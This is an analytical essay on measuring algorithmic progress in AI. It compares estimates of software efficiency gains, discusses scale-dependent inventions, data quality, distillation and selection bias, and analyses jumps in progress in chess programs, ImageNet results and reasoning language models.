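| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | AlexNet's accuracy | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | More than 100 image classifiers | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95%) |
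| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining performance | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 (95%); later 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, model families | Combined capability score | k from 12 Llama models; trend from record-setting models | 6 | 1–50 (95%, across families) |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | Band of capability scores | Ten bands of 6 to 12 models | 10 | 2–400 (range of bands) |
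| Ho and colleagues, regression | Combined capability score | Models with compute estimates | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| MIRI | Artificial Analysis score | Models from 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 (80%, around an overall view of 20) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond score | Prices of open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Capability, including post-training | Judgment based on earlier studies | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

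The gap between 3 and 20 times a year changes software's share of the total less than one might expect. If training compute grows fourfold a year, software accounts for 44% of the growth in effective compute at the lower rate and 68% at the higher one. Software's share of progress in solvers for linear and integer programming fell within the same range. The gap matters much more for projecting the compute needed for a given capability. After three years, a rate of 3 cuts it 27-fold, and a rate of 20 cuts it 8,000-fold.

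## What the residual contains besides new algorithms

All of these rates are residuals, like the productivity figures that economists have calculated since the 1950s. Economists call their method growth accounting. In its simplest form, the calculation is

residual growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Suppose output grows 3% a year, capital 4% and hours worked 1%, and capital's share is 30% and labour's 70%. Capital then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves a residual of 1.1 points.

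Economists call this remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, and often treat it as technical progress. But it also rises when workers become better educated or when statisticians miss some of the new machinery. Moses Abramovitz, who made similar calculations for the United States, warned that the remainder measures economists' ignorance of what causes growth.

For AI, the usual equation is C = A · T, where C is capability on a suitable scale, T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The analyst observes C and T and calculates A as C/T. This assumes that a better algorithm is worth the same multiple of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

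### One invention with growing gains

Suppose an old method and a new one both score 10 points on a capability measure at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 points to the old method's score and 3 points to the new one's. On a graph of score against the logarithm of compute, the scores form two straight lines that start at the same point and move apart.

| Compute used with the new method | Score | Compute the old method would need | Efficiency gain |
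|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | 10¹⁶ | None |
| 10¹⁸ | 16 | 10¹⁹ | 10 times |
| 10²⁰ | 22 | 10²² | 100 times |
| 10²² | 28 | 10²⁵ | 1,000 times |

The new method's efficiency gain over the old one grows with the square root of compute. If developers adopt the new method and then use four times as much compute each year, an analyst who compares their models with the old method will find that efficiency doubles every year, even though nobody has invented anything since the switch. The gain stops growing when compute stops growing.

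Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, C = min(A, T) · T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With T fixed at 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 raises capability from 10,000 to a million, and raising it further has no effect. If A is already far above T, the usual calculation of C/T gives T, so growth in compute looks like growth in algorithmic efficiency.

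### Experiments with old and new language models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for real inventions of this kind. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, which it began to replace in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

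They first tested individual refinements on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Most gains were small. A newer way to encode each token's position improved efficiency by 44%, a newer activation function (a simple formula applied inside the network) by 17%, and changes to the learning-rate schedule by less than 5%.

Multiplying these separate gains also exaggerates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four refinements together, the Transformer's efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, although the separate tests implied 3.43. They suspect the older components worked better with one another than with modern ones.

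They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the Transformers, and measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient. The fitted curves were

- **Transformer:** loss = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)
- **LSTM:** loss = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

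Here C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The exponent was nearly the same for a Transformer without the refinements made since 2017 (0.089) as for the modern one (0.093), so those refinements hardly changed how the gains grow with scale.

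The other important scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided their compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the older rule wastes about a fifth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but nearly 90% at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, where the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of more than nine.

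The totals quoted from this work differ because they are calculated at different amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for 2012–2023. Their own total for that period is 6,930, calculated at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they take as the frontier in 2025, the total rises to 21,400, the source of Epoch AI's figure of over 20,000. The 2025 total is close to the original 22,000 only by coincidence.

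The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 846 to the 21,400-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction contributes a factor of almost 10, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for everything else. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 91% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two scale-dependent changes. Their share of the 6,930-fold gain to 2023 is 89%.

They also give 3.18 as the factor still unexplained in 2023, but this is probably too low because the two totals behind it cover different periods. The total of 6,930 corresponds to their rate of 2.23 times a year over eleven years, while the rate they quote for the earlier estimate, 2.83 times a year, reaches 22,000 in less than ten. Over eleven years, that rate would reach about 93,000, which leaves a factor of 13 unexplained.

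The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. These models become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the measured rate of progress relative to ordinary Transformers is zero.

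### How far the experiments reach

The largest Transformers in these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a claim about 10²³ FLOP extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho raises this objection for Epoch AI and adds that the scale dependence might itself change with scale.

The LSTM curve has even less support. Epoch AI estimates that the LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves only to results from 10¹⁶ upward, so the LSTM's exponent rests on roughly a tenfold range of compute. Even the 26-fold efficiency gain at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP seems to depend on extrapolating that curve, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the Transformer. To match a Transformer trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, an LSTM would need around 10²⁷, ten orders of magnitude more than the experiments used.

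Small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimated gain over such distances. In a sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP the same. The total gain for 2023, 3,360 in this analysis, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

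Other studies give mixed evidence. Gundlach and colleagues cite one on acoustic models in which Transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs, and another in which several designs, including a hybrid of the two, improved similarly with more data. The experiments do show that an efficiency gain can depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues write that the results show "conclusively" that the usual equation is wrong, which is too strong for the model sizes that matter in forecasts.

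Observational data could in principle settle the question. If algorithms stopped improving after the switch to Transformers, later models would be no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, and a regression on sufficiently varied data would show no progress. A commenter made this point in defence of the regression in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, but acknowledged that compute and time are hard to separate in its data. Ho and colleagues could not test for scale dependence in their benchmark data, because too few of their starting models differed by several orders of magnitude in compute.

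### Better data and uncounted compute

Ho's best guess for software progress, 10 times a year, implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. His 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year implies a gain of between 64-fold and 16-billion-fold over six years. He finds a million-fold gain hard to believe because the two models' algorithms are not very different. He thinks scale dependence explains part of the gain and better data explains a larger part.

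Ho relies on Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) for the role of data. Developers used to train on largely unselected web text. They now use heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. They also spend billions of dollars on data. Millidge sees 2022 to 2024 mainly as a period of larger models and more data, but thinks new algorithms have begun to contribute more since then. One example is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of attempting tasks. It became practical partly because models trained on better data succeeded often enough to learn from their own attempts.

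Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that improved the model and the data separately. The models ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a later open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to much larger collections such as UltraFineWeb. UltraFineWeb's makers trained a classifier to predict which text would help a model most.

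The article cautions against reading the result as showing that better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. One reason is that GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. They also cite a comparison of training datasets that used 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The best dataset was about ten times as efficient as older data, but most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

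The share of the residual that comes from better training data also depends on the output measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, which better data improves only slightly. Better data improves scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning much more. It is therefore a poor explanation for the 8.4-month halving time in that study, but a good one for some of the faster rates that other studies found with benchmarks.

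Part of distillation's apparent saving comes from not counting the compute used to train the original model. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of BERT, a language model from 2018. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of its training compute, an apparent efficiency gain of 33-fold. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT. If BERT took 100 units of compute, the two together took 103, and the gain disappears. If BERT's compute were divided among ten such small models, each would account for 13 units, and the gain would be about eightfold.

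When a small model is distilled from a larger one, analysts usually count only the small model's compute. This is reasonable for a developer who can already use the larger model, but not for estimating how much compute the world needs to reach a capability for the first time. The same problem arises when a larger model generates synthetic training data. Ho doubts that this can explain all the measured progress, since some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress.

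Distillation affects prices too. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay on the sources of progress, Steven Byrnes argues that distillation is the main reason the price of running a model at a fixed quality has fallen about threefold a year. A commenter objected that distillation should improve efficiency only once, when developers first adopt it, because small and large models improve together after that. Byrnes replied that a better teacher lets developers reach the same quality with a smaller student, perhaps one with 40 billion parameters instead of 100 billion. The commenter largely accepted this. If Byrnes is right, part of the fall in prices comes from the growing compute used to train the teachers.

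The line between data and algorithms is partly a matter of convention. The same commenter would count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it, and noted that reinforcement learning tasks are useless without a method that can learn from them. An analyst who counts both data and algorithms as software progress doesn't have to draw the line, but can't say how much of the gain would remain if the supply of good data ran out.

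### Differences between laboratories

Some of the residual may be a statistical error rather than progress of any kind. Parker Whitfill shows how the assumption of equal software across laboratories can cause such an error in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). In a simplified form, the regression is

performance = a + β · ln(dataset size) + β_year · year + ε

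The rate of progress is β_year/β, and ε is the part of performance that the equation doesn't explain, including how good a laboratory's software is for its date. If laboratories with weak software compensate by using more data, large datasets will go together with low values of ε. The estimate of β, which measures how much data helps, will then be too low, and the estimated rate of progress will be too high because β is in the denominator. If the laboratories with the best software use the most data, the estimated rate will be too low.

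To find out which happens in practice, Whitfill compared the regression with experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed. The regression's β was about 0.04, roughly a ninth of the value estimated from the experiments. As a first pass, he therefore estimates that the regression overstates the rate of progress in log points about ninefold, so 0.99 log points a year would become 0.11. The compute needed for a given performance would then fall by about 10% a year and take more than six years to halve, instead of 8.4 months.

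This correction does not apply to every estimate. For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues measured the effect of compute within model families from a single developer, so differences between laboratories could not distort that part of the calculation.

A commenter replying to Byrnes gave an example of how large these differences can be. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. An analyst who assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date would conclude that software had become ten times worse in two years. The commenter thought DeepMind was ahead of the other developers. Byrnes suggested that data could explain the difference, since Gopher's training data contained about twenty times as much text from books.

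### Adding up the parts

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably produced less than a 10-fold gain, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes up to 3-fold to mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold to five refinements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and perhaps another 2-fold to changes they did not examine. He could not quantify the gain from methods for handling longer texts, and he treats training a model to reason or follow instructions as adding a new ability more than improving efficiency.

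To check his account, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later. Byrnes divides this roughly 600-fold fall as follows, with shares calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 6 | 28% |
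| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Code better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly rise in computing per dollar. Byrnes guessed the other factors to make the product 600, so the table shows that his account could be right but is not evidence for it. The total is more informative. Excluding hardware gains, the cost fell 100-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.9 a year. This is far below Ho's factor of 10 a year, but it applies to a fixed and very modest level of performance, where gains that depend on scale are small.

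The most useful correction to Byrnes's account concerned optimised code. An earlier version had allowed for up to a 20-fold gain from it. A commenter pointed out that large training runs since 2019 had used 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, a less than twofold range. Most of programmers' hard work on efficiency only makes up for the difficulty of coordinating more and faster chips. Byrnes revised his account accordingly.

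Byrnes also warns against counting such work twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who records the compute actually used has already counted that recovery as growth in compute. He suspects that double counting explains part of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. That rate would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, though someone noted in reply that Amodei was describing only the current pace.

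Another commenter argued that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six of the field's more than forty innovations, and that one they left out, a training method called Muon, gave about a twofold gain. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that their study ended in mid-2023 and was meant only to explain the earlier estimate for the same years. The small gains they found for individual refinements are therefore weak evidence about progress since then.

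### Which parts belong in a forecast

A forecaster who expects compute to keep growing at its past rate can extrapolate the whole residual, apart from statistical errors, without knowing how much of it comes from new inventions. To forecast what would happen with compute held fixed, they have to remove the part that came from using older inventions at larger scale.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.23-fold a year, and that 89% of this growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from scale-dependent changes. Three more years at that rate would bring an 11-fold gain if compute keeps growing as before, but a 1.3-fold gain if compute stays fixed and only the other 11% continues.

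Progress could exceed the second number, because a new design that works especially well at large scale could immediately bring a big improvement at today's training budgets, as the Transformer would have done for anyone still using LSTMs. But the history Gundlach and colleagues examined contains only two large changes of this kind, so a smooth yearly rate is of little use for predicting when the next one will come.

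| Part of the residual | Forecast with growing compute | Forecast with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| New inventions that help equally at every scale | Include | Include |
| Growing gains from older inventions | Include, but tie them to the growth of compute | Leave out |
| Better filtered or human-written data | Include while the supply lasts | Include while the supply lasts |
| Distillation | Include for models that follow a stronger one | Include for cheaper copies of existing models |
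| Errors from unequal software between laboratories | Correct first | Correct first |

Data is the hardest part to project. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, which suggests that better data can still raise performance when compute is nearly fixed. But *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, a forum post about Millidge's essay, predicts that developers will run out of data between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will then slow.

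Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats scale dependence as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic research won't work unless governments also limit compute. Even if all research stopped, developers with growing budgets would continue to gain from the algorithms they already have. Forethought considers scale dependence only weak evidence that past progress is an invalid guide to future progress.

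## Reading jumps when effort is assumed stable

A yearly rate of progress averages over good and bad years. To explain an unusually good year, an analyst can use Grace's second step, which is to infer that if research effort barely changes from one year to the next, a sudden gain must have another cause. This doesn't require counting researchers, but it helps to know how much extra effort the gain would have required.

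### How much effort a jump would take

The research law gives the growth rate of efficiency as δ · R^λ · A^(−β), where R is effort, λ reflects duplicated work and β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If two years start from the same level of efficiency and progress is k times as fast in one of them, then

effort in the fast year ≥ k^(1/λ) × effort in the usual year

| Progress compared with a usual year | Minimum effort if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.75 | If λ = 0.5 |
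|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 5 times | 5 times | 8.5 times | 25 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 22 times | 100 times |

These are minimums because ideas may get harder to find during the year. Suppose efficiency usually doubles once a year, but in one year it doubles five times. If each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last (β and λ both 1), the five require 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 times as much effort as a usual year, rather than five times.

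Even a rough estimate of a field's size is often enough to rule out increases in effort this large. For example, SAT solving times fell about three times as fast in 2009–2011 as in the two years before, so effort alone could explain the change only if it had at least tripled. Similarly, an analyst confident that effort rose by no more than 20% can attribute at most a 20% faster pace to effort.

The law describes average productivity, but ideas arrive irregularly. A team can put in the same effort every year for five years and have nothing to publish until the fifth. The inference rules out a surge of effort at the time of the jump, but the jump may still result from steady work over many years.

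### What else can cause a jump

Once effort is ruled out, at least six causes remain. Each has a fairly simple check, though the data for it may not exist.

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| A new insight | Do other programs improve when their authors adopt the idea? |
| New hardware | Do old programs gain as much on the new machine? |
| A changed scoring method | Do the scores of unchanged programs move at the same time? |
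| Work released all at once | Was progress unusually slow before the jump? |
| Ideas borrowed from another field | Did the idea exist earlier, and what had kept people from using it here? |
| A threshold in the measure | Does the jump disappear on a finer scale? |

Thresholds are easy to overlook because nothing unusual has to happen at the time of the jump. Suppose a competition stops solvers after 5,000 seconds and includes fifty problems that each take 8,000 seconds. If solving times fall by 19% a year, each problem takes 6,480 seconds after one year, 5,249 after two and 4,252 after three. None of the fifty can be solved within the limit after two years, but all of them can after three, although the solvers improved at the same rate throughout.

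Several causes can also coincide. An analyst then needs a comparison where only one is present. Computer chess in 2008 provides several such comparisons.

### The chess jump of 2008

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs by playing them against one another on standard machines. In 2008 the top rating on its list rose by about 300 points, or roughly six years of progress at the usual rate of 50 points a year. Grace found that this jump accounted for all the progress on the list between 2007 and 2012.

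A new program, Deep Rybka 3, had replaced Rybka 2.3.1 as the leader. At the same time, SSDF had begun to replace its 1.2 GHz Athlon computers with machines that had twice the processor speed, four cores instead of one and a 64-bit operating system. Someone who saw only the Swedish list of leaders could attribute the whole jump to either the program or the machine.

Grace separated the effects of the new program and the new hardware by looking at two other lists, the Computer Chess Ratings List (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT). Their top ratings also jumped around then, though neither list had changed its hardware, so the new program must have contributed. The Swedish list's jump was roughly 120 points larger, which was also the average gain of programs on that list when its machines changed. Grace concluded that the program and the hardware had each produced a large jump.

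Posts by the people who ran the other lists support Grace's reading, though they report slightly different measures. Banks (2008), in *CCRL update (22nd August 2008)*, put Rybka 3 ahead of every other program running on four processors by 150 points, with a similar lead on one. CCRL adjusted its playing times to a single reference processor, so faster machines could not explain the lead. Schüle (2008), in *CEGT*, reported a gain of about 80 points over Rybka's own earlier version after 633 games, on a list with much longer games than the one Grace plotted.

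SSDF also tested the new program on the old machine, a more direct comparison than Grace's. ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* gives the results. ChessBase sold both Rybka and Fritz at the time, but the ratings are SSDF's.

| Program | Old machine | New machine | Gain from the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | 2,925 | Not listed | |
| Deep Rybka 3 | 3,066 | 3,227 | 161 |
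| Fritz 11 (Deep Fritz 11 on the new machine) | 2,919 | 3,085 | 166 |
| Deep Shredder 11 | 2,913 | 3,043 | 130 |

The gap between the old leader on the old machine and the new leader on the new machine is 302 points. Changing the program first adds 141 points and then changing the machine adds 161, so software accounts for slightly less than half. This split is uncertain because Deep Rybka 3 had played only 190 games on the old machine, and its rating there has a margin of about 50 points either way. The split also depends on the missing rating for Rybka 2.3.1 on the new machine. If that program could not make good use of four cores, it would have gained less than 161 points from the new machine, and changing the machine first would give software a larger share.

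If about half of the usual 50 points a year comes from software, a software gain of 141 points still amounts to more than five years of software progress. Achieving that in one year through effort alone would have required over five times the usual effort with λ at 1, or about 32 times with λ at 0.5. ChessBase describes Rybka as the program of one man, Vas Rajlich, who can hardly have worked five times as many hours as before.

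The remaining explanations are a new insight, borrowed ideas or work that had accumulated before the release. Some evidence supports accumulated work. On the same old machine, SSDF rated Rybka 2.3.1 only 23 points above the earlier Rybka 1.2. Averaged over 2006 to 2013, the same-machine gain was also an unremarkable 37 points a year. But we can't tell from ratings whether Rajlich had found many small improvements or one big one.

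Grace found no clear progress at the top of the lists in the years after the jump. This doesn't show that chess programmers had stopped working. If the leader is 150 points ahead and its rivals gain 50 points a year, the top rating can stay flat for three years while the rivals catch up. A record of the best program therefore exaggerates how uneven progress is across the field.

Another sudden change on the CEGT list had nothing to do with chess programs. Its top rating fell by about 200 points at the start of 2012. Grace ruled out a real decline, because people could still run the previous year's programs. The leading programs had all dropped by about the same amount at once, which suggested that CEGT had adjusted its rating method. She considered whether the drop corrected a false jump of similar size in 2008, but the other lists had also jumped that year. Banks told her that some late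 jumps on the CCRL list also most likely came from experiments with its rating method.

### Measuring a jump in years

A jump of 300 Elo points can't be compared directly with a fall in error rates or a faster aeroplane. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, therefore expresses jumps in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the following calculation:

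size of jump = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. An invention now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large.

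Subtracting the elapsed years removes some jumps that only reflect a gap in the record. If a century passes without progress and a new invention then brings exactly a century's expected progress, the calculation gives zero. But if a list has a rating for every year, work released all at once can still appear as a jump, because the previous value is only a year old.

The result also depends on which earlier trend the analyst extends. AI Impacts usually assumes linear or exponential growth and calculates the rate from the first and last points of the period it considers relevant. After one jump it keeps the old rate, and it generally starts a new, faster trend only at the third point. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of one that curves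 upwards more steeply.

The investigation covered 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, and 20 of them contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Ten events produced jumps of over a century that clearly departed from a well-established trend. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. AI Impacts had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so its counts are a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies. Even in this selection, only 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps.

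Neither of the collection's two AI cases, chess and image recognition, showed a jump of ten or more years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the 2008 jump at four years and attributes it partly to new hardware. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates what appears to be the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years. The figures may differ only because one subtracts the year that had passed.

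A jump's size in years can be converted into a minimum amount of effort. If a jump of four years happens within one year, that year contains five years of progress, so k is 5. Without the new hardware, the Swedish jump would have required at least five times the usual effort, or 25 times if λ is 0.5. A jump that is small by AI Impacts' standards can still be much too large for a change in effort to explain.

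### The ImageNet result of 2012

AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition is a harder case than chess, because no second competition held any of the causes fixed. The error rate was the share of photographs for which all five of a program's guesses were wrong. The best program in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts, and the best in 2011 still got at least a quarter of the images wrong. AlexNet cut the error to about 15%. (AI Impacts gives 15.3% in one place and 16.4% in another.)

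AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured the jump on three scales, using the 16.4% error figure. The table reconstructs the calculation with a 2011 error of 25.8%, the value AI Impacts' results imply.

| Scale | Progress, 2010–2011 | Progress, 2011–2012 | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 percentage points | 9.4 percentage points | 3 years |
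| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

AI Impacts considered the last two scales more plausible, because halving a 2% error rate should be harder than reducing a 50% rate to 49%. But the competition was only two years old, so the earlier trend is just the difference between two results. If the 2011 winner had been slightly better or worse, the jump would be a very different size. Taken at face value, the three estimates of its size would require at least four to seven times the usual effort.

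Grace quotes a 2013 email in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun explained the result. He said the method was his own "good old convolutional net", a type of neural network for images, with a few tricks added. He thought it succeeded because of a "ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs", which let the team train a model in about a week on a single machine. They used a large dataset and spent eight months trying out ways to improve the results.

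LeCun's account includes four of the possible causes: an older network idea, graphics chips that were new to this use, code that made those chips effective, and a large dataset that made training worthwhile. As with the SAT solvers in the crossed experiment, much of the gain probably came from the combination. LeCun had an interest in crediting the older method, which was his, but he gives at least as much credit to fast code.

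The eight months of work were ordinary research effort. A small team could not have multiplied the whole field's effort several times over in that time, so the stable-effort inference still holds here. But it shows only that something other than more research made the difference, which could have been hardware, data, code or an old idea that had become practical.

The jump then changed the amount of research effort. LeCun wrote that Google was stunned by the result and bought the company Geoffrey Hinton had formed with his students. Success attracts money and researchers, so the assumption that effort is stable is often least reliable just after a jump.

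### When effort grows smoothly

Even before 2012, effort was not stable in every area of computer vision. Grace thought work on face recognition had most likely increased, because the US government was spending more on biometrics, the identification of people by physical features. The Department of Defense's annual biometrics funding rose every year from 2007 to 2011, from $376.8 million to $769.7 million, or about 20% a year on average.

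Funding is only a rough measure of research effort, since it can also pay for equipment and its use in the field. But if effort did grow at this rate, the consequences would be quite different for sudden and gradual gains. The next table shows the most that growing effort could speed up progress. The lower number in each range assumes λ = 0.5 and the higher assumes λ = 1. All of these numbers would be lower if ideas get harder to find.

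| Growth of effort | Maximum speed-up after one year | Maximum speed-up after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 20% a year | 1.1–1.2 times | 1.3–1.7 times |
| 100% a year | 1.4–2 times | 2.8–8 times |

If effort grows 20% a year, that growth cannot explain a fivefold jump in a single year, so such a jump still points to another cause. But it could account for much of the change in a trend that is 1.5 times as steep after three years. To explain a jump, an analyst therefore only needs to assume that effort changes smoothly, while explaining a lasting change in slope requires knowing how much effort has grown.

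This distinction matters for AI because the leading laboratories are growing fast. If their effort doubles every year, progress could become several times faster within three years without any new kind of insight. Growth in effort may also not be smooth, because a laboratory can now greatly increase the computing it uses for AI assistants within months.

Jumps and changes of slope often occur together, which makes them harder to interpret. AI Impacts found that one superconducting material, discovered in 1987, was 140 years ahead of the trend in the highest temperature at which any material superconducts. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. The discovery may have shown researchers a better class of materials, or persuaded many more people to join the search. We could choose the first explanation if we knew that effort had stayed stable, but without a measure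 of effort, the temperature record fits both equally well.

### The acceleration since 2024

Language models show a similar combination. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability: its own Capabilities Index, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, METR's time horizon and a coding test called WeirdML V2. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. It then added the next result to the early part and repeated the test.

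On every measure except WeirdML, progress from 2023 onwards clearly sped up compared with a single straight line. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the data best overall. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI found the same broad pattern when it interpolated between record-setting models, so more frequent releases alone don't explain the acceleration.

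The capability scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* let us measure this jump roughly the way AI Impacts does. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4 (March 2023) at 1.60 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 1.81, a gain of about 0.17 units a year. About three months later, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which scores 2.16 when it reasons at length. That further gain of 0.35 units would have taken about two years at the earlier rate. Subtracting the three months between the releases leaves a jump of roughly 1.8 years.

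This jump is tiny compared with the *Great Eastern*'s, but it took only three months. Progress over those months was about eight times as fast as before, which would have required at least eight times the effort if effort alone were responsible. The new method of training models to reason is a much more plausible explanation. The estimate rests on just three models with uncertain scores, so it indicates only the approximate size of the jump.

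Algorithmic progress also explains only part of the jump. Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, models began to produce long chains of reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and models used more computing to answer each question. A model that scores higher because it computes for longer is like a chess program that moved to a faster machine in 2008. Epoch AI had no way to hold computing constant for every new model, as SSDF could by running new programs on the old machine.

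The faster slope is more ambiguous than the jump. Under the research law, progress two to three times as fast requires at least two to three times the effort if λ is 1, and four to nine times if λ is 0.5. Laboratories that double their effort every year could reach those levels within one to three years. Training compute also kept growing, and Epoch AI did not subtract its contribution, so the slope doesn't measure software progress alone.

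The shape of the curve could in principle help distinguish more effort from a better method. Smoothly growing effort would bend the trend upwards gradually, while a new method adopted within a few months would produce a sharp break. Epoch AI's pair of lines has such a break, but on each individual measure several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the later results about as well. The data are therefore too sparse to determine how much each contributed to the steeper slope.

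On WeirdML, models write code with only five attempts and no outside tools, and a single straight line fit their progress best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not directed their recent reinforcement learning at this unusual setting. The measures that did accelerate mostly concern mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. If more effort had improved everything equally, WeirdML should have accelerated as well. This evidence is weak, though, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models and could easily have missed a change in slope.

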